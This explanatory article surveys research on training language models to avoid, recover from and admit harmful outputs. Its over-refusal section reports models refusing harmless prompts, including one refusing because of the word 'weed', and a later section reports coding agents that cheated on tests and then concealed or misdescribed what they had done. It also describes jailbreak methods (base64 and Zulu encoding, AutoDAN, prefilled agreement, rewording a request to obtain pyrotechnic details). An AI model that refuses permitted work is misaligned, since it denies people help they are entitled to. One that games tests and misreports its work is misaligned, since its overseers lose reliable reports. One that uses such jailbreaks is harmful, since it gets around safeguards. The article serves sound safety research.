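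Crowd workers found the model trained with fine-tuning alone less harmful than the one trained only to be helpful, but more harmful than one trained with human feedback on both helpfulness and harm. Bai and colleagues therefore used fine-tuning mainly as a starting point for reinforcement learning, so that the model would already produce reasonable answers that the reward could strengthen.

In this second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. In the bicycle example, one might be the polite complaint, and the other the same complaint with a jibe about the brother's income. A separate feedback model takes the conversation, a principle and both answers, and makes a multiple-choice selection of the less harmful answer. If it gives the polite answer a probability of 80 per cent, the stored comparison consists of the prompt, both answers and the number 0.8. Unlike the fine-tuning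 set, this dataset keeps the worse answer so that a reward model can learn to score it lower. The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human judgments of helpfulness, then continued with reinforcement learning as usual.

A score gap of $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.4$ best fits a single comparison with a target of 80 per cent, and a gap of 4.6 best fits one with a target of 99 per cent. Under the formula for the best policy with $\beta = 0.5$, the first gap multiplies the odds in favour of the better answer by 16 and the second by about 9,800. This difference may explain why Bai and colleagues got more extreme responses from models trained on probabilities close to 0 or 1, which the feedback model produced when it reasoned step by step before choosing. Restricting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent, which would multiply the same odds by at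 most 2.25, worked better.

The finished models were rated less harmful than those trained on human feedback about harm, and they almost never gave evasive answers. The comparison somewhat favoured the finished models. The researchers had told crowd workers to prefer an explained objection to an evasion when both were equally harmless, while the models trained on human feedback had learned from older data that rewarded evasion. Training for too long also caused a problem common with imperfect rewards, as the models became harsh towards people who asked bad questions, or ended their answers with stock reassurances that the user was "valid, valued, and cared for".

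### Does telling a model to do better work?

Constitutional AI depends on a model's ability to write something better when told to. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested this ability in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, using models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. Despite its title, the paper studied prevention by instruction, since the models received the instruction with the question and had no earlier answer to correct.

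One test uses questions that can't be answered from the information given. In one example, a grandson and a grandfather are trying to book a taxi, and the model is asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The correct choice is that nobody can tell, and the bias score measures how far a model's other choices follow stereotypes. Asking the largest model for an unbiased answer lowered its score by about 43 per cent. When the model also wrote out how it might avoid stereotypes before choosing, the reduction was about 84 per cent.

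Ganguli and colleagues concluded that the ability appears at around 22 billion parameters. This is hard to judge from the taxi-style questions, because smaller models had bias scores near zero and so little to correct. A pronoun test gives better evidence. Models of every size tended to match pronouns to the share of women in an occupation, but a plain instruction to avoid this helped only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes the threshold in its title, and *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues that models are neither morally sensitive nor good at using outside feedback when they correct themselves.

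An instruction can also overcorrect a model's bias. In a third test, a law professor asks whether to admit a student to a class. With no instruction, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than an otherwise identical white student. With the instruction and written reasoning, it was 7 points more likely to recommend the Black student.

Repeating the instruction helps for a while. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked a model with 7 billion parameters to improve its answers over several rounds. On multiple-choice questions about social bias, it reached its best performance in the first round. When it had to write non-toxic text, the gains levelled off after about six rounds. The researchers also tracked the toxicity of the model's internal representation of the text with a probe,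 a small classifier that detects a property from a network's hidden states (the numbers that represent the text processed so far). This toxicity fell over the rounds and then stabilised.

Liu and colleagues then inserted an immoral instruction at rounds 2, 5 and 8. Each time, the model's internal representation immediately became much more toxic, even after several rounds of good instructions. The earlier improvement had depended on the text in the conversation, and the model's weights had not changed. They take their results to support the view that this kind of self-correction is superficial and draws on what the model had already learned in pretraining.

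That is less of a problem for Constitutional AI, because the model needs to produce a better answer only once, under instructions the developer controls, and training then puts the answer into the weights. Ganguli and colleagues suggested doing the same with their own results, by generating answers with the instruction in place and then fine-tuning on the questions and answers with the instruction removed. The model can then give the better answer without being asked for it.

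### A constitution that gives reasons

In January 2026 Anthropic published a far longer constitution for its Claude models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes the model's behaviour. It is also the "final authority" on what Anthropic wants Claude to be, and the company aims to keep all its other training and guidance consistent with it.

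The accompanying announcement, Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, says Claude uses the constitution to write several kinds of material on which Anthropic can train later models: material that helps a model learn what the constitution contains, conversations to which it might apply, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. The responses and rankings resemble the two training stages used in 2022. The material about the constitution itself differs more from the earlier method, which trained models on answers and comparisons shaped by the principles but not on the principles themselves.

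The constitution's text has also changed from a list of separate principles to a document that mostly explains why Anthropic wants certain behaviour, with fixed rules for a few high-stakes cases such as help with biological weapons. To illustrate the risk they see in unexplained rules, Askell and colleagues describe a model trained always to recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions, even when this does not serve the person. The model might learn that it is the kind of entity that puts protecting itself first, and that trait could then appear in conversations unrelated to emotions.

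This is a claim about how training carries over to new situations, and Anthropic tested the teaching of reasons in 2026. Using the constitution in training does not guarantee the result, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it.

### Reasoning about the rules before answering

Constitutional AI uses the critique to help make the training data but leaves it out of the training examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that keeps the reasoning in the examples. OpenAI developed it for o1 and related reasoning models.

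The developers start with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. They put the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy in front of a prompt, and the model reasons about the policy and then answers. They filter the results using a reward model that has access to the policy. They then delete the policy text and fine-tune on the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. Finally, they train the model to use its reasoning more effectively, using reinforcement learning with scores from the same reward model.

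For the bicycle message, the policy text might cover harassment. The model could reason that it must not help demean a private person but may help with a firm complaint, and then answer with the polite message. The fine-tuning loss is the same as before, except that $y$ now includes the reasoning. Since the policy is no longer in the prompt, the model can reproduce this reasoning only by learning what the policy contains.

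The trained model can thus correct a draft and prevent a harmful output in the same pass. If it writes a cruel message in its hidden reasoning and then rejects it, the user never sees the message. This protection depends on the system keeping the reasoning hidden and on the reasoning changing the answer.

OpenAI illustrates the method with a user who asks, in a simple letter-substitution code, how a pornography site could take payments that the police could not trace. In its hidden reasoning, o1 decoded the request, identified the code as a trick to get around the policy, and concluded that it should refuse. OpenAI found that o1 was better than GPT-4o at refusing harmful requests and at accepting harmless ones. But the two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from reasoning about the policy.

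Later papers have adapted this method. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a stronger model writes the reasoning and a weaker one learns to imitate it. Larger teacher models produced fewer harmful responses on the training prompts. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) adds worked cases to short written rules. After training on these cases, an 8-billion-parameter model could reason to a correct refusal without having seen a detailed policy.

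There is good evidence, though, that much of this reasoning has little influence on the answer. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Before a model had written any visible reasoning, a probe on its hidden state could predict fairly well whether it would refuse. The researchers also cut the reasoning off after the first fifth and sampled eight final answers from that point. The eight mostly agreed on whether to refuse, with disagreement averaging less than 0.2 on a scale where coin flips would score 0.875.

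Between 15 and 34 per cent of the reasoning texts switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. But 71 to 92 per cent of the switches had no significant effect on the final answer. In about three quarters of cases, the outcome was almost fixed before the switch.

If a model settles on refusing a dangerous request before it starts to reason, prevention has still worked because the output is safe, and for a blatant request there may be nothing to deliberate about. The results are more worrying for borderline requests, where reasoning was supposed to help most. Compared with answering at once, reasoning changed the usual outcome for at most 30 per cent of prompts, and no model got better at handling both harmful and harmless ones. Ri and colleagues found that the few influential switches nearly always moved the answer in the direction of the text, so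 the reasoning can matter. They studied only models of moderate size, and a much larger model might make more use of its reasoning.

### Steering during training or afterwards

Fine-tuning can also teach a model unintended traits, such as flattering its users, if the training examples show those traits alongside the intended behavior. Developers can try to remove such a trait after training or keep the model from learning it in the first place. Anthropic compared the two approaches in its 2025 work on persona vectors.

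As Lambert explains, researchers compute a persona vector by collecting responses that show a trait and responses that do not, then subtracting the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first. Adding a multiple of this vector $v$ to the hidden states, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, strengthens the trait if $\alpha$ is positive and suppresses it if $\alpha$ is negative.

Steering afterwards uses a negative $\alpha$ whenever the finished model writes, while preventative steering uses a positive $\alpha$ during fine-tuning, pushing the model towards the bad trait, and stops before release. Suppose the training examples would move the model 3 units towards flattery. If the added vector already supplies those 3 units, the model can fit the examples without changing its weights in that direction, so the finished model is close to where it started once the vector is removed. *Inoculation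 Adapters* (2026) tested the method independently, adding the vector at a single layer of the network (the 20th of 28 in one model), at every token and with a strength of 1 or 5.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compared preventative steering, which is applied during training, with steering the finished model. Both reduced the unwanted traits, but preventative steering kept more of the model's general ability. Steering the finished model could lower its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, especially when the steering was strong, plausibly because it alters every answer, including those in which the trait would never have appeared.

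Steering a finished model seems to harm its output much more in some cases than in others. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), models steered towards various traits scored 49.3 for coherence, against about 88 when a prompt asked for the same traits. But *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used steering to counter malicious instructions, and restored good behaviour almost fully with little loss of coherence or ability. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) may help explain the difference. It found that the usable strength depends on the trait, the layer and the model, and that a setting that looks safe on the data used to choose it can fail on new data. The case for acting during training is therefore reasonable but not conclusive, because a careful choice of method can make steering afterwards much less harmful to the output.

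### Refusing too much

The main drawback of all this training is over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports one case where a model trained to reason about safety policies refused a harmless instruction because it contained the word "weed". Such mistakes are a side effect of the model applying what it learned from some prompts to similar ones.

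Safety fine-tuning can make a model refuse many more harmless prompts. Ri and colleagues tested six training methods for making reasoning models safer. One of them, STAR-1, fine-tunes a model on 1,000 examples of reasoning based on written policies. On a model with 8 billion parameters, it cut compliance with harmful prompts from 86.9 to 41.0 per cent but raised refusals of harmless ones from 6.0 to 45.5 per cent. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the same training cut refusals of harmless prompts from 44.9 to 14.8 per cent but raised compliance with harmful ones from 26.5 to 71.7 per cent. The researchers chose difficult harmful prompts, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Still, most of the methods changed how willing a model was to answer in general, without making it better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

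Inserting a short safety reminder at the start of the reasoning worked no better. In one model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, it reduced compliance with harmful prompts from 70.6 to 30.7 per cent but raised refusals of harmless ones from 21.2 to 49.1 per cent.

The safe answers that developers choose for fine-tuning may cause part of the trouble. A typical one contains a statement of refusal, a reason for it, or both. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared these options in models from four families. Models trained on the reasons alone accepted far more requests that only looked harmful than models whose examples included the refusal statement, and they still complied with few of the harmful ones. Telling the other models to think step by step did not eliminate the difference. These results are consistent with how the loss works. A stock refusal is the same string of tokens for every topic, so a model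 can lower its loss by learning to produce it whenever a prompt looks suspicious, whereas a reason has to mention what is wrong with the particular request.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model for exploring in its hidden reasoning how to give an unsafe response, while still requiring a safe final answer. Working out what an unsafe response would involve helps the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and the trained model made fewer unnecessary refusals. It also resisted attacks that plant harmful text in its reasoning, presumably because it had practised recovering from such text. Using the method would be reckless in a system that shows users the reasoning, since that reasoning can contain harmful content.

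Under refusal training, the model judges whether the request is acceptable, which encourages people to rephrase. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows that OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details for setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a slightly blunter request asked for the same details. OpenAI's alternative is to judge the answer instead of the request. This method builds on deliberative alignment, but the fine-tuning examples show three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests something else.

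Reinforcement learning then multiplies two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

With invented scores for the bicycle request, the cruel message might get $1.0 \times 0 = 0$, a bare refusal $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, and the polite complaint $0.7 \times 1 = 0.7$. A severe violation scores zero however helpful it is, and a refusal that offers no help scores very low. Training on these scores therefore favors the most useful answer that is still safe.

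To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one with the new method and one with refusal training, and compared them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained with the new method was safer on requests that could have good or bad purposes, and about equally safe on the rest. On malicious requests, its safe answers scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, because it offered warnings and alternatives where the other model refused. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90 per cent of its answers safe, against 87 per cent for the other model, and found it more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons, against 30 per cent for the other model. It also produced a third fewer clearly unsafe answers.

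OpenAI tested its own models, but the matched pair makes the results better evidence than most comparisons between released products. The tests measure helpfulness more thoroughly than needless refusal, so they don't show how often the new model still refuses harmless requests.

Multiplying the scores also has a drawback, because a slightly harmful answer can earn a higher reward than a safe one if it is helpful enough. For example, a bicycle message with a mild insult might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, giving it a reward of 0.72, narrowly higher than the polite message's. In the matched comparison, safety fell slightly on malicious requests for help with illicit acts. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably of low severity, the kind this reward penalises least.

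## The case for recovery during the answer

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024), a study from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, argues that models will probably always give some unsafe answers. Developers train on a fairly small set of safety examples, mostly in English, and hope the training generalizes to a practically endless range of prompts. Earlier researchers got past GPT-4's safety training by writing harmful requests in Zulu or in base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. GPT-4 had plausibly learned to read both in pretraining, but its safety training had not covered them.

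A model that has started an unsafe answer tends to continue unsafely. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model may find it easier to judge whether an answer is safe after writing some of it. For example, the harm in a request written in an unusual code may be hard to recognize until the first line of the reply gives instructions for a crime.

If a model begins a harmful answer 5 per cent of the time and abandons 70 per cent of those answers, 1.5 per cent of its answers end up harmful ($0.05 \times 0.30$). But a 70 per cent recovery rate could be hard to reach, because a prompt strange enough to get past prevention may also keep the model from noticing that its answer is harmful.

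### A token that discards the draft

Zhang and colleagues add a reset token to the model's vocabulary. After writing this token, the model starts its answer again. Once the answer is finished, software deletes everything up to and including the token and returns the rest to the user. Until then, the unsafe opening stays in the text the model reads, which may help it write a safer second attempt.

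Teaching this takes a prompt $x$, a safe answer $y^+$ and an unsafe answer. The researchers cut the unsafe answer at random points until a safety classifier judged the opening unsafe. A very short opening might show no sign of harm, and a long one would waste tokens. With $u$ for the unsafe opening and $R$ for the reset token, the fine-tuning loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\ln \pi_\theta(R, y^+ \mid x, u) \;-\; \ln \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

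In the bicycle example, $u$ might be "You're a selfish leech" and $y^+$ the polite complaint. The first term trains the model to follow the insult with a reset and the polite complaint. The second is ordinary fine-tuning on the safe answer. The insult appears only to the right of the bar, as text the model reads, so the loss does not train the model to write it. If the loss covered the insult too, the model would learn to insult the brother first and then start again.

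After this stage the models still hardly ever reset. The researchers therefore continued with DPO, using two kinds of pair:

| Purpose | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage useful resets | Start of the insult, reset, polite complaint | The whole insulting message |
| Discourage harmful resets | The whole polite complaint | Start of the polite complaint, reset, insulting message |

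Because the two answers in each pair share an opening, the terms for that opening cancel in DPO's loss. Training on these pairs teaches the model what to do after it has begun an insult, but doesn't directly make it less likely to begin one. Ordinary DPO on a safe and an unsafe answer directly reduces that likelihood, because those answers usually differ from the start.

### How much safer the models became

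Zhang and colleagues used two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, in versions without earlier safety tuning. They trained comparison models on the same data without resets, then tested every model on 1,033 prompts designed to draw unsafe answers. Each model generated its most probable token at every step, and a classifier labelled the answers.

| Training | Gemma-2-2B, unsafe answers | Llama-3-8B, unsafe answers |
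|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Fine-tuning with resets | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| Fine-tuning and DPO with resets | 6.1% | 1.5% |

For Llama, the full method cut the number of unsafe answers from about 55 to about 15, and scores on a general test of helpfulness changed little. Llama Guard 2, the classifier that judged whether answers were safe, had also helped select the training examples, so the models may partly have learned to write answers that it labels safe.

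The advantage grew when the models drew their tokens at random, as chatbots commonly do. The Llama comparison model gave unsafe answers to 14.4 per cent of the prompts, and the model with resets did so for 2.8 per cent. When each model answered every prompt ten times, the comparison model gave at least one unsafe answer to 66 per cent of prompts and the reset model to 16 per cent. Recovery therefore helps a lot against a user who keeps asking, but 16 per cent is still far too high for a public service.

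Resets also worked well when an attacker supplied the first words of the answer, such as a cheerful agreement to help. The success rate of this attack on Llama fell from 85.0 to 2.6 per cent. Resets worked less well against AutoDAN, a program that refines long, manipulative prompts, which succeeded 37 per cent of the time against Llama and 60 per cent against Gemma. Gemma reset in only 23.5 per cent of these cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompts were too different from Gemma's training, so recovery failed for much the same reason that prevention does.

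Llama did reset in 84.5 per cent of the AutoDAN cases. But 37 per cent of its answers were unsafe and only 15.5 per cent contained no reset, so at least 21.5 per cent of all answers were unsafe even after a reset. After a reset, the model answered the same manipulative prompt again. A provider could avoid this second attempt by returning a fixed refusal after every reset.

### The cost of holding text back

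After DPO, Llama reset on 49.9 per cent of the 1,033 prompts, nearly ten times as often as the comparison model gave an unsafe answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that some resets interrupted safe drafts. The preference pairs probably contributed to these needless resets, because none penalises a reset from one safe answer to another. The researchers mention that pairs could be added to do this, but they did not try it.

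On these prompts, users waited about a second longer on average for the first token of the final answer, and the system produced about 12 per cent fewer useful tokens per second. The slowdown in everyday use would be much smaller, since the models almost never reset on ordinary requests. Operators can also make resets rarer by lowering the reset token's score before the software computes probabilities. Lowering it by 5 divides the token's odds by about 150, which removed most of the slowdown with little loss of safety. Lowering it by 20 doubled the rate of unsafe answers.

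The extra second covers the time spent on discarded text, but not the time a system must wait to be sure that no reset is coming. Like a content filter, a reset protects the user only from text that the system is still holding back. The model can reset at any point, so the system must hold back the whole answer to guarantee that the user sees none of the discarded text. A system that generates $v$ tokens per second and always holds back the latest $B$ tokens delays the text by $B/v$ seconds. At 50 tokens per second, holding back 100 tokens means a delay of two seconds, and if the model resets after 250 tokens, the user has already seen 150 of them. A reset also cannot undo a command that has already run.

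### Removing or flagging the faulty passage

If a model has written pages of correct code and a single offensive comment, a full reset would discard the code too. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to repair only the faulty part. After a harmful passage, the model writes a special token, copies the passage, writes a second token and then writes a replacement. The tokens can differ by type of harm, so an operator could, for instance, turn off the rule on medical information for a medical researcher. In a test with 100 answers that began helpfully and then turned toxic, ordinary chat models continued unsafely in 52 to 69 per cent of cases, compared with 6 to 9 per cent for models trained with this method.

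The training data made general answers worse. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* that a model trained on this kind of data won only 28.2 per cent of comparisons with an ordinary chat model on general answers. They instead inserted harmful passages into good answers, so that the correct continuation was already known, which raised the win rate to 49.4 per cent. They also replaced the copying with a shorter command, "backtrack by x tokens", which tells the software how much to delete. A small buffer can then be enough if the model notices the harm quickly.

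Reinforcement learning followed, with a language model as critic:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without backtracking | +1 |
| Writes a harmful answer without backtracking | −1 |
| Deletes a harmful passage and continues well | +1 |
| Deletes a harmful passage and continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes a harmless passage | −0.5 |

Unlike the earlier preference pairs, this scheme penalises needless corrections. If corrections always succeed, backtracking increases the expected reward only when the passage is more than about 43 per cent likely to be harmful. But a harmful passage that the model corrects receives the same reward as an answer that was safe throughout, so the scheme encourages prevention only to the extent that corrections sometimes fail. If 90 per cent of corrections succeed, a harmful passage followed by backtracking receives an average reward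 of 0.88 instead of 1.

The results fit these incentives. On a set of harmful requests, an ordinary chat model gave unsafe answers 24 per cent of the time, and the model trained to backtrack did so 1 per cent of the time. When Sel, Keshava and colleagues blocked the backtracking tokens, the trained model's rate rose to 18 per cent. Training had therefore made the model's first attempts only a little safer, and most of the improvement came from deleting harmful text. The test may somewhat understate how much safer the first attempts became, because a model trained to rely on backtracking may do badly when it can't backtrack.

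The comparison with prevention is also weaker than it looks. Reinforcement learning without the backtracking rewards lowered the unsafe rate only from 24 to 22 per cent. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger gain from ordinary reinforcement learning, which raised a model's share of safe answers to openly harmful requests from 58 to 97 per cent. The models and prompts differed, but a better-trained comparison model might have given fewer unsafe answers for backtracking to correct.

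A model can also warn of harm without correcting it. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, trained models to insert a warning token into harmful answers. One part of the training loss makes the warning more likely in harmful text. Two others keep the text after a warning, and answers to harmless requests, close to what the original model would have written. This avoids the large changes in behaviour that refusal training can cause, but it leaves the harmful answer intact, so the provider has to watch for the warning and block the text. In the tests, a token probability of 0.1 or 1 per cent, depending on the model, was enough to flag an answer, even if the model did not write the token. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can ignore the warning.

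### When the user has already seen the text

Some models correct themselves without deleting text. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Course-Correction*, gave ten open models the first 10 to 80 tokens of a harmful answer and checked whether they corrected themselves within the next 32. Llama3-Instruct did so 96 per cent of the time. The largest Qwen2 model, with 72 billion parameters, did so 18 per cent of the time, while one a tenth of its size managed 85 per cent, so larger models are not always better at this.

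To teach a model to correct itself partway through an answer, Xu and colleagues ranked six answers to each of 50,000 harmful requests. A fully safe answer ranked first, followed by four that corrected themselves progressively later and one that was harmful throughout. Each set gave 15 preference pairs, five of which favoured the fully safe answer over one that began harmfully. This ranking places recovery below prevention, whereas the backtracking reward treats the two as equal. After training, Llama2-Chat corrected itself 83 per cent of the time, up from 62 per cent, and the success rate of one common attack fell from 71 to 39 per cent. If the text appears as the model writes it, though, the user still sees the harmful opening before the model refuses to continue.

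Recovery is less reliable across a whole conversation. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) asked 48 master's students to attack a model with 7 billion parameters and analysed 597 of the conversations. A classifier found unsafe replies in 202 of them. In 87 of those (43 per cent), the model later gave a safe reply, but often followed it with another unsafe one. With a larger classifier, the share was 34 per cent.

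These figures are weak evidence of how well models can recover. Students usually moved on once an attack had worked, which gave the model few chances to recover, and a safe reply counted as recovery even if the user had asked something harmless. The first classifier agreed with the researchers' labels only 77 per cent of the time, and the larger one 70 per cent. The study does show that one model, without training for recovery, often did not return to safe behaviour before the conversation ended.

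### Recovering in hidden reasoning

Reasoning models can also change course in their hidden reasoning, before they write any of the answer, so that no harmful output reaches anyone.

Peng and colleagues trained models to recover from unsafe reasoning by starting a model's reasoning with up to 500 words of it from another model. The model earned a high reward only if it overrode this start and gave a safe answer. For harmless requests, they inserted overcautious reasoning that the model had to override in order to help. The training also improved behaviour when nothing was inserted. On manipulative prompts, one 8-billion-parameter model gave safe answers 89 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning. It also refused fewer harmless requests.

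But this worked best when about half of the prompts came with inserted reasoning. When every harmful training prompt did, the model was less safe than at intermediate proportions, and Peng and colleagues report that it failed to learn to begin reasoning safely by itself. The model therefore still needed training in prevention as well as recovery.

Inserted reasoning may also differ from the mistakes a model makes on its own. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the model's own failures. A guard model marks where the reasoning turns unsafe. Training then restarts the model from the text up to that point and rewards a safe final answer. On one set of manipulative prompts, Qwen3-8B gave safe answers 95 per cent of the time with this method, compared with 80 per cent with the method of Peng and colleagues. However, a model has to recognise harm to recover from it, and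 when attackers disguised the harm gradually within the reasoning, the two models tested recovered in only 23.5 and 37 per cent of cases.

### Recognising harm after ten tokens or none

Models also learn recovery in advance, from feedback on earlier harmful text, and it must carry over to new harmful openings just as prevention must carry over to new prompts. Defenders of prevention can therefore ask why a model that recognises harm after writing ten tokens could not learn to recognise it before writing any, since it wrote those tokens in response to a prompt it had already read.

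Some of the evidence for recovery supports this reply. In one example from Zhang, Chi and colleagues, a user asks for a manifesto calling on workers to commit violence. The model writes "Sure," and then resets. That word isn't harmful, so the model must have relied mainly on the request, which it could have refused at once. Xhonneux and colleagues found that their training pushed models to give the warning immediately after the prompt. To limit this, they had to exclude the first positions of the answer from training for two of their three models. Researchers can examine hidden states to test whether models in general detect harm that early.

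The reply is weaker when the harm depends on which answer the model happens to draw. With $u$ now standing for any possible opening,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = \sum_u \pi_\theta(u \mid x)\, P(\text{harm} \mid x, u)$$

Suppose an innocent question about chemistry leads to a dangerous answer one time in 20. Before the model writes the first token, even a perfect judge can only put the risk at 5 per cent. After ten tokens, the risk may be close to 0 or close to 100 per cent. Refusing at the start would block 19 good answers to stop one bad one, while a well-timed reset would discard only the bad one.

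Training can also prevent harmful answers without making the model refuse, by lowering the probability of the particular tokens that lead towards them. This requires the model to predict where a sentence is heading before writing it, whereas a reset only requires it to detect harmful text it has already written.

Sel, Keshava and colleagues blocked backtracking in an experiment that gives a rough idea of how often the later tokens matter. The model gave unsafe answers 18 per cent of the time with no backtracking, 7 per cent when it could backtrack anywhere except the middle of an answer, and 1 per cent with no restriction. About a third of the benefit therefore came from catching harm in the middle, where judging the prompt alone is least likely to be enough.

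## The case for remorse and admission after the answer

Some harmful outputs will get past both prevention and recovery, and what the model does next may still matter. It can offer words of apology or regret, which is called expressed remorse. It can also show functional remorse, in which past harm triggers a state or signal that changes its later behaviour. Functional remorse does not imply feeling, and either kind can occur without the other. For example, a chatbot can apologise to one user and then give the same bad answer to the next. Functional remorse is possible even in a machine that cannot speak, if it becomes more cautious after an accident.

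### A robot with a guilt variable

The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed software for military robots that combined prevention with functional remorse. His report to the US Army Research Office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), lists a separate component for each. An ethical governor checks each planned use of lethal force against the laws of war and the mission's rules, and blocks any that would break them. An ethical adaptor responds after a strike has gone wrong.

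In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe a simulated test of the governor. A drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it may attack, and its controller orders a strike. The governor blocks the order because the cemetery counts as a protected cultural landmark, and the system gives the commander the reason.

The governor also estimates the collateral damage of a strike before allowing it, and the adaptor is there in case the estimate is wrong. After each strike, the robot compares the damage it observes with the estimate. If the damage exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin, the software raises a number $V$, called guilt:

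$$V \leftarrow V + a(\beta - \theta), \qquad \beta = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \sigma_k \beta_k + \tau$$

Each of the four values $\beta_k$ measures a different kind of damage and is weighted by $\sigma_k$. The weight is 1 for a noncombatant death, 50 for noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's importance allows, and 25 for excess damage to civilian buildings. Any casualty on the robot's own side sets guilt to its maximum. The robot's guilt threshold is $\theta$, operators can add an adjustment $\tau$, and $a$ is smaller for more important missions. Arkin and colleagues adapted the formula from a psychological model of how likely a person is to feel guilty.

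In their example, the robot carries guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun. The mission is of medium importance, so $a = 0.75$, while $\theta$ and $\tau$ are in effect zero. The robot expects no civilian harm from its first strike and drops a bomb. It kills two noncombatants and badly damages a building, each a one-step underestimate, so guilt rises from zero to

$$0.75 \times [(2 \times 1) + (1 \times 50) + (1 \times 25)] = 57.75$$

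Each class of weapon has a guilt threshold, which is lower for more destructive weapons. A value of 57.75 exceeds the threshold for the bombs, so the adaptor disables them for the rest of the mission. The robot attacks its second target with a missile and again kills more noncombatants than it had estimated. Guilt reaches the maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon. The robot can still fly reconnaissance, but it cannot fire again until people have reviewed the mission or an operator overrides the adaptor. Only such an override can lower guilt during a mission. Arkin and colleagues chose these numbers arbitrarily to show that the mechanism works.

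This example is a good argument for functional remorse. The governor permitted the first strike because the damage estimate was wrong, and only the result revealed the error. The adaptor then acted at once, without anyone retraining the robot. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin writes that the adaptor is meant to make the event that caused the guilt less likely to recur.

An obvious objection is that two people are already dead. *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, published by the technology-ethics institute IEET, notes that such software starts working only after the weapon has committed an atrocity, and that Arkin admits this. The adaptor also leaves the faulty damage estimator unchanged, so the robot is just as likely to misjudge the next target, although the adaptor limits how destructive that mistake can be. Arkin and colleagues intended a review after each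 mission to produce new prohibitions for the governor, so that remorse would lead to prevention, but they had not yet built that part.

The scaling factor is also questionable, because on a high-importance mission, where $a = 0.5$, the first strike would add only 38.5 points. The robot could make the same mistake twice and still be allowed to use some of its weapons.

### Admission as a source of feedback

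A different reason for a model to express remorse is that doing so can alert people to harm they would otherwise miss. Developers cannot train on a failure that nobody has noticed, and sometimes only the model can report it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which AI agents cheated on programming tasks where one automatic test contradicted the instructions. The agent recognised the contradiction in its reasoning in 97 per cent of them. It told the user at least part of what it had done in 55 per cent, but in 34 per cent it recognised the problem and then either said nothing about it or misdescribed the code. In those cases a truthful report, with or without an apology, would have let the user reject the work.

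OpenAI's confession training, from December 2025, aims to make models report their own misbehaviour. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the model writes a separate confession after its main answer, and developers reward the confession for honesty regardless of how well the model did the task. The method had low false-negative rates, meaning that the confessions seldom left out misbehaviour.

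A simple scoring example shows why the rewards have to be separate. Suppose that a model earns 1 point for passing a test, even by cheating, and another for an honest confession:

| What the model does | Task reward | Honesty reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and admits it | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cheats and conceals it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fails honestly and says so | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model gains a point for admitting what it did in its answer, whatever that was. If a single grader scored the answer and the confession together, the model could lose its task reward by confessing, and training would teach it to hide what it did.

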